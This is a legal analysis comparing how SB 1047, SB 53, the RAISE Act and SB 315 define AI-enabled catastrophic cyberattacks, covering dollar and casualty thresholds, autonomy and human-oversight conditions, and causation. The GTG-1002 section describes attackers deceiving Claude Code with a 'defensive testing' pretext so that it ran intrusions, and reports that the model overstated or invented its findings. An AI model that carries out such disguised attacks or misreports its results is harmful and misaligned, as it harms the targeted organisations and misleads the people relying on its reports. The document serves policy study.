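SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for California inflation every year from 2026. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no such adjustment, so its $1 billion threshold will gradually become easier to meet. At 3 per cent inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money. Over the same period, SB 1047's threshold would have risen from $500 million to about $672 million, and it would have taken more than twenty years to reach $1 billion.

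SB 53's yearly review covers only who is regulated, so it provides no way to correct the harm threshold. The July version had the same limit, although it let the attorney general directly change the definition of a large developer. The legislature can amend the threshold at any time, but it has not told any agency to check whether 50 people or $1 billion is still the right figure.

### An attack on the power grid

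Suppose an attack destroys $300 million worth of transformers and other grid equipment. The blackout costs businesses $900 million in lost sales, and 40 people suffer serious injuries. The table covers only the size of the harm, not the other parts of each definition.

| Text | 40 serious injuries | $300 million of equipment and $900 million of lost business | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Not relevant | $1.2 billion if "damage" includes lost business, $300 million if it doesn't | Probably |
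| SB 1047, as enrolled | Possibly "mass casualties" | As above | Probably |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Too few | $300 million, plus any lost business that counts as "rights in money or property" | Doubtful |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | Too few | As above | Doubtful |
| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Too few | $300 million, plus any lost business that counts as property | Probably not |

Under the enacted laws, more than $700 million of the $900 million would have to qualify as lost property. Some of it might. If the blackout spoiled $100 million of food in supermarket freezers and ruined $50 million of unfinished goods in factories, counting that damage would raise the total to $450 million. That is still $550 million short of the threshold, and most of the remaining losses are sales that never took place.

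Eleven more serious injuries would make the attack large enough, regardless of property damage. This could happen if the blackout lasted another winter night or a hospital's backup generator failed. A developer assessing the risk in advance can't know how many people would be injured. If a blackout with 51 or more serious injuries is a foreseeable and material possibility, the risk is large enough, even if the developer thinks 40 is the most likely number.

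### Three real attacks

The same test can be applied to the three past attacks below, although the companies involved reported costs in categories that don't match the laws' wording. Humans carried out all three attacks, so these examples illustrate only the size of harm.

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military hackers spread in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It made computers unusable around the world. In 2018, *Wired* published a White House estimate that the total damage was more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck reported about $260 million in lost sales for 2017, and about $285 million in manufacturing and clean-up costs after some insurance payments.

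Merck's figures show why a headline total is a poor guide to property loss. The lost sales probably don't count under SB 53, and only part of the other costs went on restoring damaged systems and data. But NotPetya was so large that it would pass SB 53's $1 billion threshold even if only slightly more than a tenth of the White House estimate was property loss. There is also a good case for treating it as a single incident, since the damage came from one piece of software that the attackers released on one day.

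The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days and led to petrol shortages in the Southeast. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department later recovered about half. Its chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that restoring its systems would cost tens of millions of dollars. The attackers got into the company's business computers but did not damage the pipeline, which the company shut down as a precaution.

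On those figures, Colonial's property loss was a small fraction of $1 billion. SB 1047's broader term, "damage", could have covered losses to airlines, petrol stations and other businesses, but those are hard to add up, and it's far from clear that they reached $500 million. So one of the best-known attacks on American infrastructure may not have met the threshold in any of these texts.

Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. Hackers encrypted its systems in February 2024, and many hospitals and pharmacies could not get paid for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. Most of that was what the company called direct response costs, and the rest was lost business. The response costs included rebuilding the payment platform and the extra medical spending that resulted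 when the company suspended some of its checks on care.

This attack easily passes SB 1047's dollar threshold if "damage" includes the costs of disruption. It may or may not pass SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage or loss. The ransom is a loss of property, and the cost of repairing or replacing a damaged system is a normal way to measure damage to it. The lost business and the extra medical spending are not property in any obvious sense. A court would need a breakdown of the response costs to decide whether the property loss exceeded the threshold.

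The casualties are also uncertain. In an American Hospital Association survey, about three quarters of the hospitals that responded reported direct effects on patient care, but the survey didn't count injuries. Delayed treatment can seriously harm people without anyone tracing the harm to a cyberattack, so the casualty test may miss such injuries.

### Are the thresholds too high, or impossible to test?

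In his critique *New York's RAISE Act*, Eden, a lawyer at BurgherGray, argues that developers can't meaningfully test for harms of this size before they release a model. He reasons that such harms emerge from interactions among a model, its users and the outside world, and that a closed test environment can't reproduce millions of users. He was writing about the original figures of 100 people or $1 billion, but the argument applies equally to 50 people. Eden expects "compliance theater", in which developers carefully document tests that predict little. He mentions a list of prohibited AI applications as an alternative, though he concedes that legislators would struggle to anticipate every harmful one.

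Nobody can run a billion-dollar cyberattack in a laboratory, as he says, but developers can test whether a model can do what such an attack would require, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software or taking over a simulated company network. Under SB 53, large developers must already cover something like this in their frameworks. Committee staff quoted an example from Google, which had set a warning level for models that could cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Testers can at least roughly measure such a reduction.

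The difficult step is estimating how much harm a capability could cause. If a model can take over a simulated network of 50 computers, its developer still has to judge whether it could do a billion dollars of damage to real networks, whose defenders would try to stop it. Two careful companies with identical test results could reach different answers. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would not remove this problem, though companies would have more past attacks of that size to compare with.

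Another complaint is that the thresholds are too high. The Colonial Pipeline attack supports this, as do statistics on ordinary cybercrime. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI systems doubled the number of such crimes, the additional losses would be many times SB 53's threshold, though perhaps no single incident would come close to it.

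Supporters of the bills thought it was right to exclude smaller harms. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a web page supporting the bill, says it focuses on models capable of "extraordinary harms". The committee's staff told legislators in 2024 that the bill would prohibit the use of a model "only in extreme cases". Fraud and ordinary hacking are already crimes, and victims can sometimes sue. A low threshold would also have required developers to address many more harms, which might have drawn attention away from the worst ones. Because the thresholds apply to foreseeable risks, they exclude less than a list of past attacks suggests. For example, a model that could shut down a fuel pipeline for days might also be able to shut down several for a month.

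This defence suits SB 1047 better than the laws that followed. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing dangerous models, and there was a good case for reserving such a drastic rule for extreme harm. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, which is much less of a burden, so one might have expected a lower threshold. The casualty figure fell during 2025, but the dollar figure is twice SB 1047's and covers fewer kinds of loss.

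## Must the AI system carry out the attack without human supervision?

Under the three enacted laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 1047 set no such condition for attacks on critical infrastructure, and SB 53 still had none for cyberattacks in July 2025.

### SB 1047's separate tests

In California's enrolled SB 1047, only the crime limb required the model to act "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a hacker has a model attack a water utility and reads every command before letting it run. The crime limb would not apply, because the hacker is supervising closely. The cyber limb would apply, because it covered a model's attack on critical infrastructure regardless of supervision. If the hacker supervised an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange just as closely, neither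 limb would apply, because an exchange is probably not critical infrastructure.

Supporters of SB 1047 had human attackers in mind. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. He explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would be liable only if its model "materially enabled the malicious actor".

Even the part of the definition that dealt with crimes covered some cases where a model helped humans commit them, because its list of crimes included soliciting, aiding and abetting. If a gang left a model running with little supervision, and the model found stolen passwords and passed them to other thieves, its conduct could qualify even if it stole nothing itself.

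### From "autonomously" to "no meaningful"

| Text | Autonomy condition | Did it apply to cyberattacks? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early 2024 | The model "autonomously engages in conduct" that would be criminal | Not if the target was critical infrastructure |
| SB 1047, amendments proposed in June 2024 | The model "autonomously engaging in conduct" that would be a serious or violent felony | Not if the target was critical infrastructure |
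| SB 1047, as enrolled | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Not if the target was critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "No meaningful human intervention" | Yes, since they could count only as crimes |
| SB 53, July 2025 | "Limited human intervention" | No |
| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Yes |

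The word "autonomously" appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of an early version of SB 1047 and in the June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By the end of August, the drafters had replaced it in the part of the definition that covers crimes. Calvin's overview covers the August amendments in some detail but omits this one, so the reason for the change is unclear.

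"Autonomously" describes how the model works, while "limited human oversight" describes how closely people supervise it, so a model can work autonomously for hours while someone watches every step.

The enrolled bill still used "autonomously" in its definition of a reportable safety incident, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". So when the drafters meant a model acting on its own initiative, they said so. The crime limb has no equivalent words, so a model that committed a crime at a user's request could qualify if the user paid little attention to how the model did it. The difference between "limited" supervision and none is easy to miss. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, paraphrased the crime limb more strictly, as covering "unsupervised acts".

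SB 53's final phrase, "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," seems to combine two earlier ones. "No meaningful" appears in the June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, and the three nouns appear in SB 1047. This borrowing is an inference, because the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compares SB 53 with the RAISE Act but doesn't include the phrase's origin.

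Changing "limited" to "no meaningful" narrows the definition by leaving out attacks with sparse but real supervision. Listing three nouns after "no" narrows it further, because the presence of any one of them takes an attack outside the definition. For example, an attack is excluded if a person oversees it without ever intervening. In SB 1047, the same list arguably broadened the definition, because a model might have qualified if any one of the three was limited.

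### SB 53 in July 2025: assistance was enough

The version of SB 53 that legislators considered in July had a separate list of "dangerous capabilities". According to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a catastrophic risk had to involve one of four:

- giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack";
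- committing certain crimes "with limited human intervention";
- evading the control of the developer or user.

The cyberattack item had no autonomy condition. The committee's own amendments that month reworded the list of crimes but left the cyberattack item alone.

Assisting a cyberattack was enough to meet this part of the definition, but the other parts still applied. A model that corrected the grammar in a phishing email would have assisted in an attack, but the attorney general would have struggled to show that it materially contributed to a billion-dollar loss. If a model did materially contribute to a large enough harm, and the developer could have foreseen it, it didn't matter that a human was in charge.

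This was broader than SB 1047, which required precise instructions and a critical infrastructure target. It was also broader than SB 53's own provision on weapons, which required "expert-level" help, because any help with a cyberattack counted.

The list also had a second function under the committee's amendments, which would have required developers to include thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their published safety protocols and to tell the attorney general the first time a model reached one. The definition of a dangerous capability contained no casualty or dollar figure, so a developer would have had to address how well its models could help hackers even if it thought a billion-dollar attack was too remote to count as a catastrophic risk.

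### The September merger and who had asked for it

By September 5, the drafters had moved the contents of the separate list into the definition of catastrophic risk. They left the items on weapons and on evading control nearly unchanged. They combined the other two into the single item in AGORA's copy of the statute, where the autonomy condition applies to both cyberattacks and crimes.

The enacted law dropped the word "assist". It no longer covers attacks that a model carries out itself under real human supervision, which the July text had covered with the word "conduct". The law also dropped the duties tied to dangerous capabilities, and it requires thresholds only for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk".

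The drafters could have merged the lists without any of this by copying "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" into the new definition as a separate item, as they did with weapons. Leaving out assistance was a separate decision, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions only the "collapsing" of one definition into the other.

Its September analysis also kept passages that fit the July text better. Staff still warned that a frontier model can "write the underlying code for a virus or malware", which often means helping a human, and still described AI as lowering technical barriers for attackers, including hackers who work for governments. Legislators who relied on those passages could easily have thought the bill covered such help.

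Staff included the merger in their list of concessions to opponents, but the list doesn't name the group behind each change. The letters in the July analysis suggest that this one came from a coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. The coalition complained that SB 53's use of three overlapping terms for risk was "confusing and overly complex" and asked legislators to unify them. It also objected to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", arguing that existing software tools could already do that. It pointed out that criminals already use ordinary computers to disrupt infrastructure with ransomware.

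The coalition had suggested leaving out "cyber threats" and had also objected to the item on crimes with "limited human intervention". It did not propose an autonomy condition for cyberattacks, at least in the letter that staff quoted. The final text looks like a compromise that kept cyberattacks in the bill but removed help with them.

The Chamber of Progress, another opponent, made a related complaint about the item on evading control, fearing that regulators would judge companies on "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The enacted text does refer to a model "doing" the listed things, while the July text referred to its "capacity" to do them. But the coalition's letter matches the September changes much more closely than the Chamber's complaint does. It isn't clear who wrote the new wording.

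### Why help with weapons counts and help with hacking doesn't

Suppose one person grows anthrax and releases it at a concert, and another hacks a power company and cuts off a city's electricity during a winter storm. Each gets expert-level guidance from a frontier model but carries out every step personally, and each attack seriously injures sixty people. If the other parts of the definition are met, SB 53 covers the model's role in the anthrax attack but not its role in the blackout. The July version of the bill would have covered both.

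A practical reason to treat weapons differently is that a human will almost always do the physical work, since a language model can't culture bacteria or carry a canister into a concert hall. If the weapons provision required the AI to act without human supervision, it would cover very little. The same requirement still leaves some cyberattacks covered, because a model can carry one out by itself. This explains why help with weapons has to count, but not why help with hacking should be excluded.

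Weapons assistance and cyberattacks may also overlap. If a hacker uses a model's guidance to open the valves on a chemical plant's chlorine tanks, the attorney general could argue that the model assisted in the "release" of a chemical weapon. SB 53 doesn't define "chemical weapon", but the federal criminal statute on chemical weapons includes toxic chemicals that someone intends to use to cause harm. A developer would reply that an industrial storage tank is not a weapon, and that the argument would bring back the supervised cyberattacks that the legislature had removed. The developer's reading seems more natural, but the question is unsettled.

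The better argument for the distinction is that defenders need hacking skills as much as attackers do. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A model's explanation of how to exploit a flaw in a web server can help either a tester or a criminal. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for help releasing anthrax. Under the July text, almost any model good at programming had the capacity to assist in a cyberattack.

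This argument is weaker than it seems, because SB 53 would only have required developers to address the help in their published documents, not banned it. In its letter, the trade coalition conceded that dangerous capabilities mattered only "to the extent they create catastrophic risk".

Another argument for covering only unsupervised attacks is that existing criminal law fits them badly. Prosecutors can charge a person who directs an attack, but if a model attacks a company without supervision, there may be no human who intended the result. On this view, a law about AI developers should address that gap and leave attacks directed by people to the police.

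Criminal prosecution works well against a teenager in Sacramento, but badly against hackers employed by a foreign government, whom American prosecutors often indict and rarely arrest. It also can't restore a power grid after an attack. The argument that criminal law is enough would also apply to someone who makes a nerve agent with a model's help, yet SB 53 doesn't rely on criminal law alone in that case.

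The condition also seems to fit the working group's advice to focus on risks that older technology didn't pose. An attacker who has to supervise each attack can run only so many at once, and a model that needs no supervision removes that limit. But computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s, as NotPetya did in 2017. The new risk is that a model can adapt its approach to each network it finds, with or without a supervisor.

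The main objection to the condition is that supervision does not make an attack less harmful. A blackout lasts just as long if someone approved each step, and a skilled supervisor who corrects the model's mistakes may well make it last longer. The condition is also least likely to cover the most capable attackers, since professional hacking teams have the most reason to supervise their tools.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

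In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a hacking group it called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, the month Newsom signed SB 53.

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They split the work into small technical tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, which shows how hard it is to separate dual-use help from misuse.

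Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from scanning a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided what data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours before a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

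Some outside security researchers doubted that the model had been so independent. Even if the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is right, it measures how much of the work the model did, while the laws depend on whether a human supervised it. People can supervise an attack without carrying it out themselves, so the points at which humans made decisions matter more than the percentage.

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful". California's privacy regulator addressed a similar question in its 2025 regulations on automated decisions, which apply only if a business uses technology to replace human decision-making. Under those regulations, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations deal with matters such as loans and jobs, and a court wouldn't have to apply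 them to hacking, but they are a reasonable guide to whether human oversight is meaningful.

GTG-1002's operators probably exercised meaningful human oversight over the best-known AI-run hacking campaign of 2025. They reviewed the AI's output, presumably understood it, and could say no. Their approvals also came at the points where the attack became more serious. An identical campaign with catastrophic results would therefore probably fall outside the enacted definitions.

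The contrary argument is that a few minutes of review can't cover several hours of work. Anthropic described a model that made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for anyone to follow as it happens. The attorney general could also treat each break-in separately and argue that the model broke into particular systems between approvals, without human oversight. This argument would be stronger if the operators had approved everything without reading it, and weaker if a human had specifically authorised the break-in.

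The earlier texts would have treated the campaign differently. Four to six human decisions per campaign easily fits "limited" oversight, so SB 1047's crime provision could have applied. Under its cyberattack provision, human supervision would not have mattered for any target that was critical infrastructure. SB 53's July text required only that the model conduct or assist in the attack. However, the harm Anthropic reported was far below all the thresholds.

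### Choosing a target, approving steps and watching

The table shows whether attacks with four different levels of human involvement would probably meet each autonomy condition. It does not consider the other parts of the definitions, such as the size of the harm.

| What the human does | SB 1047's crime limb | RAISE Act, as passed | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a target, then leaves the model to it | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
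| Watches closely and could stop the attack, but never does | Arguably counts | Probably counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Approves a few major steps, as in GTG-1002 | Probably counts | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Approves every command | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Choosing a target is an important human decision, but it comes before the conduct that anyone could supervise. The structure of SB 53 supports the view that this choice alone is not meaningful oversight. If it were, the autonomy condition would exclude nearly every attack that a person had ordered. That would leave mostly attacks by models that had evaded their users' control, which the definition already covers in a separate provision. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

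Approving steps is closer to the ordinary meaning of oversight, so the dispute is over how carefully the person reviews each step. Someone who clicks "yes" two hundred times an hour without reading provides little oversight. An attacker who knew about the condition could easily add such clicks, though few attackers will plan around a definition that doesn't regulate them.

New York's original wording and SB 53's differ most when a person watches an attack and lets it continue. Because that person has not intervened, the attack could have met the condition in the RAISE Act as passed. But the person may well have exercised "oversight" or "supervision", and either is enough to take the attack outside the enacted laws. The watching would have to be meaningful, which presumably requires someone who understands what the model is doing and can stop it. One person glancing at a dashboard that tracks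 five hundred simultaneous attacks would probably not qualify.

This argument assumes that the attacker's own supervision counts as human oversight, but the law doesn't specify whose oversight it means. In other laws about AI, oversight usually means a safeguard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill on AI in state-run infrastructure, describes a "standardized approach for human oversight" in which designated staff monitor the systems that agencies use. If "oversight" also means a safeguard in SB 53, a criminal who directs an attack isn't overseeing it, and GTG-1002 would count after all.

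A court would probably reject the reading that a thief's supervision doesn't count, although the reading is attractive because such supervision protects nobody. The words "intervention" and "supervision" are neutral and cover a thief's involvement. The reading would also bring most assisted hacking back into the law soon after the legislature had removed "assist" from the text.

A developer might argue instead that its own monitoring counts as human oversight. Anthropic's staff, for example, investigated GTG-1002's accounts and banned them. Monitoring could count as meaningful oversight if a human reviewer at the developer watches the attack as it unfolds and can cut off access. It is harder to describe software that flags suspicious accounts for later review as human supervision of the attack.

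The definition concerns foreseeable risks, so a developer assessing a new model can't assume that every attacker will supervise it as carefully as GTG-1002 did. If a model can run an entire campaign with six human approvals, some user may let it run with none, and that possibility can be a catastrophic risk even if most attackers stay involved.

The condition therefore excludes the most attacks when a model is useful to a hacker but too unreliable to work alone. Claude was apparently in that position in 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. The developer of such a model could reasonably conclude that it was unlikely to carry out a catastrophic attack unsupervised, while knowing that it made supervised attacks much easier.

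## When does a model's help to a human hacker count?

Under SB 1047, a model's help to a human hacker counted if the model gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure, and those instructions materially enabled enough harm and went beyond what an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Under the enacted laws, help with a cyberattack doesn't count, because the autonomy condition restricts the laws to attacks that the model carries out itself.

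SB 1047 needed limits like these because almost any capable model can give a hacker some help, such as explaining how a network works, fixing a bug or translating a manual. The limits changed several times during 2024, and SB 53 kept some of them even though it does not cover most of the help they applied to.

### The difficulty test, February to June 2024

Under early versions of SB 1047, a model had a hazardous capability only if it could enable a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The California Legislature's text of April 16 uses this wording, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version describes the same test.

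For hacking, this roughly separated real help from trivial help. Suppose a gang wants to shut down a port's computer systems. If a model lets one amateur do in two weeks what would otherwise take five specialists six months, the attack would be significantly more difficult without it. If the model saves the specialists an afternoon of typing, the attack would be about as difficult without it.

The comparison was with having no covered model at all, so a company couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's was equally helpful. But the text didn't specify who had to find the attack difficult. Shutting down a port without a model might be nearly impossible for a student but routine for a professional, so a developer could have reached opposite answers depending on which attacker it considered.

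Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a different problem in June. They argued that the test might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". By the same reasoning, if a model broke into a power company by itself, its developer could have replied that skilled hackers do that too.

Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that a user could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore replaced the difficulty test with an exclusion for information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", which made the bill broader. At that stage a model only had to have "caused or enabled" the harm, so custom-written code that made an attack slightly easier could count if nobody had already published it.

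Staff admitted the exclusion was imperfect. They thought it would give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. It also didn't deal with information that was online only because another advanced model had produced it. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

### The August 2024 amendments

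The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on August 15 with many amendments, which Wiener had made partly at Anthropic's request, according to SC Media. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the Assembly amended the text on August 19 and August 22.

The August 15 changes to the bill affected enforcement, auditing, open models and whistleblowers, among other areas. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described several as significant concessions to industry, including an end to lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurs. Calvin's overview is more precise, noting that the attorney general could still seek penalties where there was an imminent risk to public safety.

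Developers now also had to take "reasonable care", rather than give "reasonable assurance", that their models wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk. So a developer that had taken sensible precautions would not have broken the law merely because a hacker got around them.

The drafters made three other changes that summer that determined what kind of help counted: they added "precise instructions" to the cyber provision, added "materially" to the causal link, and rewrote the public-information exclusion.

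### "Precise instructions"

The committee's June proposal covered any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled, if the harm was large enough. By August 22, the cyberattack provision required the harm to come from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" such an attack.

It isn't clear who asked for this change, and Calvin doesn't mention it in his overview. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August bill, describes the cyberattack clause as covering a model's precise instructions but leaves out attacks that the model conducts. The guide may reflect an intermediate draft that covered only instructions, or it may just be imprecise.

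The bill didn't define "precise". A general account of how ransomware gangs operate is surely too vague, and a step-by-step plan for taking over a named utility's control system is surely precise enough. A guide to attacking a common brand of equipment that names no victim is harder to classify. "Precise" most naturally means that the instructions are exact about what to do, so such a guide could count even though the reader still has to choose a target.

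A developer could have argued that "instructions" means directions to a person, and that a model which hands over a finished program has supplied a tool instead. The attorney general could have answered that a program is a set of precise instructions for a computer. A court would probably have rejected the developer's reading, because it would have exempted working programs, which are often more useful to hackers than a list of steps.

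The clause would still have excluded some help that could be decisive, because the model wouldn't be telling anyone how to conduct an attack. For example, a model might write a convincing email that tricks an engineer into revealing a password, or search thousands of stolen files for a diagram of the network.

If the attorney general had argued that vaguer help counted under SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms, a standard rule of interpretation would have weighed against it. Courts prefer a specific provision to a general one on the same subject, and there would have been little point in requiring precise instructions if the catch-all also covered vaguer help.

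### "Materially enabled"

The August amendments changed "caused or enabled" to "caused or materially enabled". The enrolled bill also excludes harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model didn't cause or materially enable.

Calvin explains the change with the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model didn't help, ordinary tort law wouldn't treat the developer as having enabled the harm. He says the amendment confirms that SB 1047 didn't override this principle.

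The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that judges would often consider whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the harm wouldn't have happened without it. This fits California law, where juries normally decide whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, and it generally isn't if the same harm would have occurred anyway.

To some extent this brought back the comparison that the committee had removed in June. The old test concerned how much harder the attack would have been without the model, while causation concerns whether it would have happened at all. Suppose a professional team uses a model to shut down the port in a week, and would otherwise have needed two months. The attack would have been significantly more difficult without the model, but the team might still have caused the same damage.

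Causation also determines whose abilities matter, at least after an attack, because a court would assess the hacker who carried it out. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no particular hacker to assess, so it has to consider everyone who might use the model, and the model would enable the least skilled users most.

#### Open models and modified copies

The causation wording mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company cannot cut off access. SC Media reported that even after the August amendments, critics feared that developers of open models would be responsible for what others did with them. Eight members of Congress warned Newsom that this could discourage companies from releasing such models. Martin Casado, a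 partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing".

Calvin's example is of limited help to these companies. Training a covered model cost more than $100 million, so very few hackers could have made one from scratch. The defence would mainly help if a much smaller and cheaper model could also learn the dangerous skill.

The amendments' $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was more helpful to people who modify models, but the original developer still had its own duties.

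The California Legislature's enrolled text covers derivatives of a covered model, but it lists a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the cheap fine-tuning that a hacker would be most likely to do. It looks like a drafting mistake, since the June version had no such minimum. The attorney general could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, because the hacker needed it to make the modified copy.

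#### Should developers answer for misuse at all?

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because developers can't foresee or block every harmful use. It was writing about shutdown duties and open models, in a passage the Assembly committee quoted in June. According to an opposition letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the bill's perjury penalty could send developers to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener removed that penalty in August.

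Anthropic took the other side of this argument, although it didn't support the bill as it stood in July. Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee dated July 23, compares a model to a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, because it couldn't realistically have prevented the attack. Developers can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The company wanted developers to share liability if flaws in their safety plans materially contributed to a catastrophe, even one partly caused by someone else.

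The comparison works less well for hacking than for weapons, because a refusal that stops a criminal may also stop a defender, and attackers such as GTG-1002 can disguise what they are doing. These difficulties show only that developers can't prevent all misuse, which "reasonable care" didn't require.

SB 53 uses "materially contribute" instead of "materially enable". "Contribute" is probably a little easier to satisfy, because a model can contribute to an attack that would have succeeded without it, but it is strange to say that the model enabled such an attack.

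### Information that is already public

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude information a model outputs if the public can get it elsewhere, but their tests differ in three ways.

| | SB 1047, as enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information | "An ordinary person" | Not specified |
| How closely the public version must match | Not specified | "In a substantially similar form" |
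| Sources that don't make it public | Covered models and their derivatives | Any foundation model |

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had none of these details. Calvin explains that the drafters added the reference to an ordinary person so that the bill would still cover a model that did what only specialists could do with public material. His example is the "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make a bioweapon, which would count even though anyone could download the papers.

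The same problem arises in hacking. A manufacturer's manual, a conference talk and a utility's purchasing records might all be online, and the few people able to combine them might learn how to disrupt that utility. On Calvin's reading, a plan that a model assembled from these documents is not accessible to an ordinary person, though "accessible" could also mean only that a person can obtain the documents.

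SB 53 would probably treat the plan the same way, but for a different reason. Its pieces are public, but nobody has published anything substantially similar to the finished plan.

The two tests could give different results when a single public document contains all the information. Suppose a researcher publishes a sixty-page technical report on a flaw in widely used software, and a model turns it into simple steps for a beginner. An ordinary person could download the report but couldn't follow it, so on Calvin's reading the steps could count under SB 1047. Under SB 53, which doesn't mention the reader's ability, a developer would argue that the steps contain the same information as the report, while the attorney general would argue that they take a very different form. It's hard to predict who would win.

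SB 53's exclusion is stricter than SB 1047's when the source is another AI model. Many small models are free to download and cost far too little to train to be covered models. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed out that an ordinary person could get the same instructions from one of them. That argument fails under SB 53 because a small general-purpose model is still a foundation model.

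In June 2024, committee staff noticed a flaw, which was that information online might have come from another advanced model. Both texts partly fix this, because a developer can no longer rely on answers taken directly from a rival model. But if someone copies those answers onto a website, the website is arguably a separate source, and neither text requires anyone to trace where its contents came from.

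The discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, included a proposal for a much wider exemption. It would have let models do anything that human experts could already do, perhaps only for cyber risks. Models could have written computer viruses, for example, because people already write them. This would have exempted nearly all help with hacking, including help that turned beginners into experts. SB 1047 instead compared the model with what an ordinary person could find.

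The drafters of SB 53 added the exclusion late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the July 2025 text doesn't mention one, and its September analysis lists the exclusion among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. By then the drafters had also removed help with cyberattacks, so from the start the exclusion had little effect on hacking and mostly limited what counts as help with weapons.

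### A model combined with other software

Hackers usually connect a model to programs that scan networks, test passwords or move files. Both texts exclude some of the harms that these combinations cause.

SB 1047 excluded harms caused by a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to "the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. SB 53 excludes such harms if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If a gang breaks into a hospital with an ordinary hacking toolkit and uses a model only to translate the ransom note, the model's developer could rely on either exclusion.

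The wording matters more when the model directs the tools by choosing which program to run, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Under SB 1047, a developer could have argued that the model added nothing to a scanner's ability, because the scanner works exactly as well without it. The attorney general would have replied that the tools could do far more damage under the model's direction. SB 53 avoids this dispute because a model that directs an attack obviously contributes to the harm.

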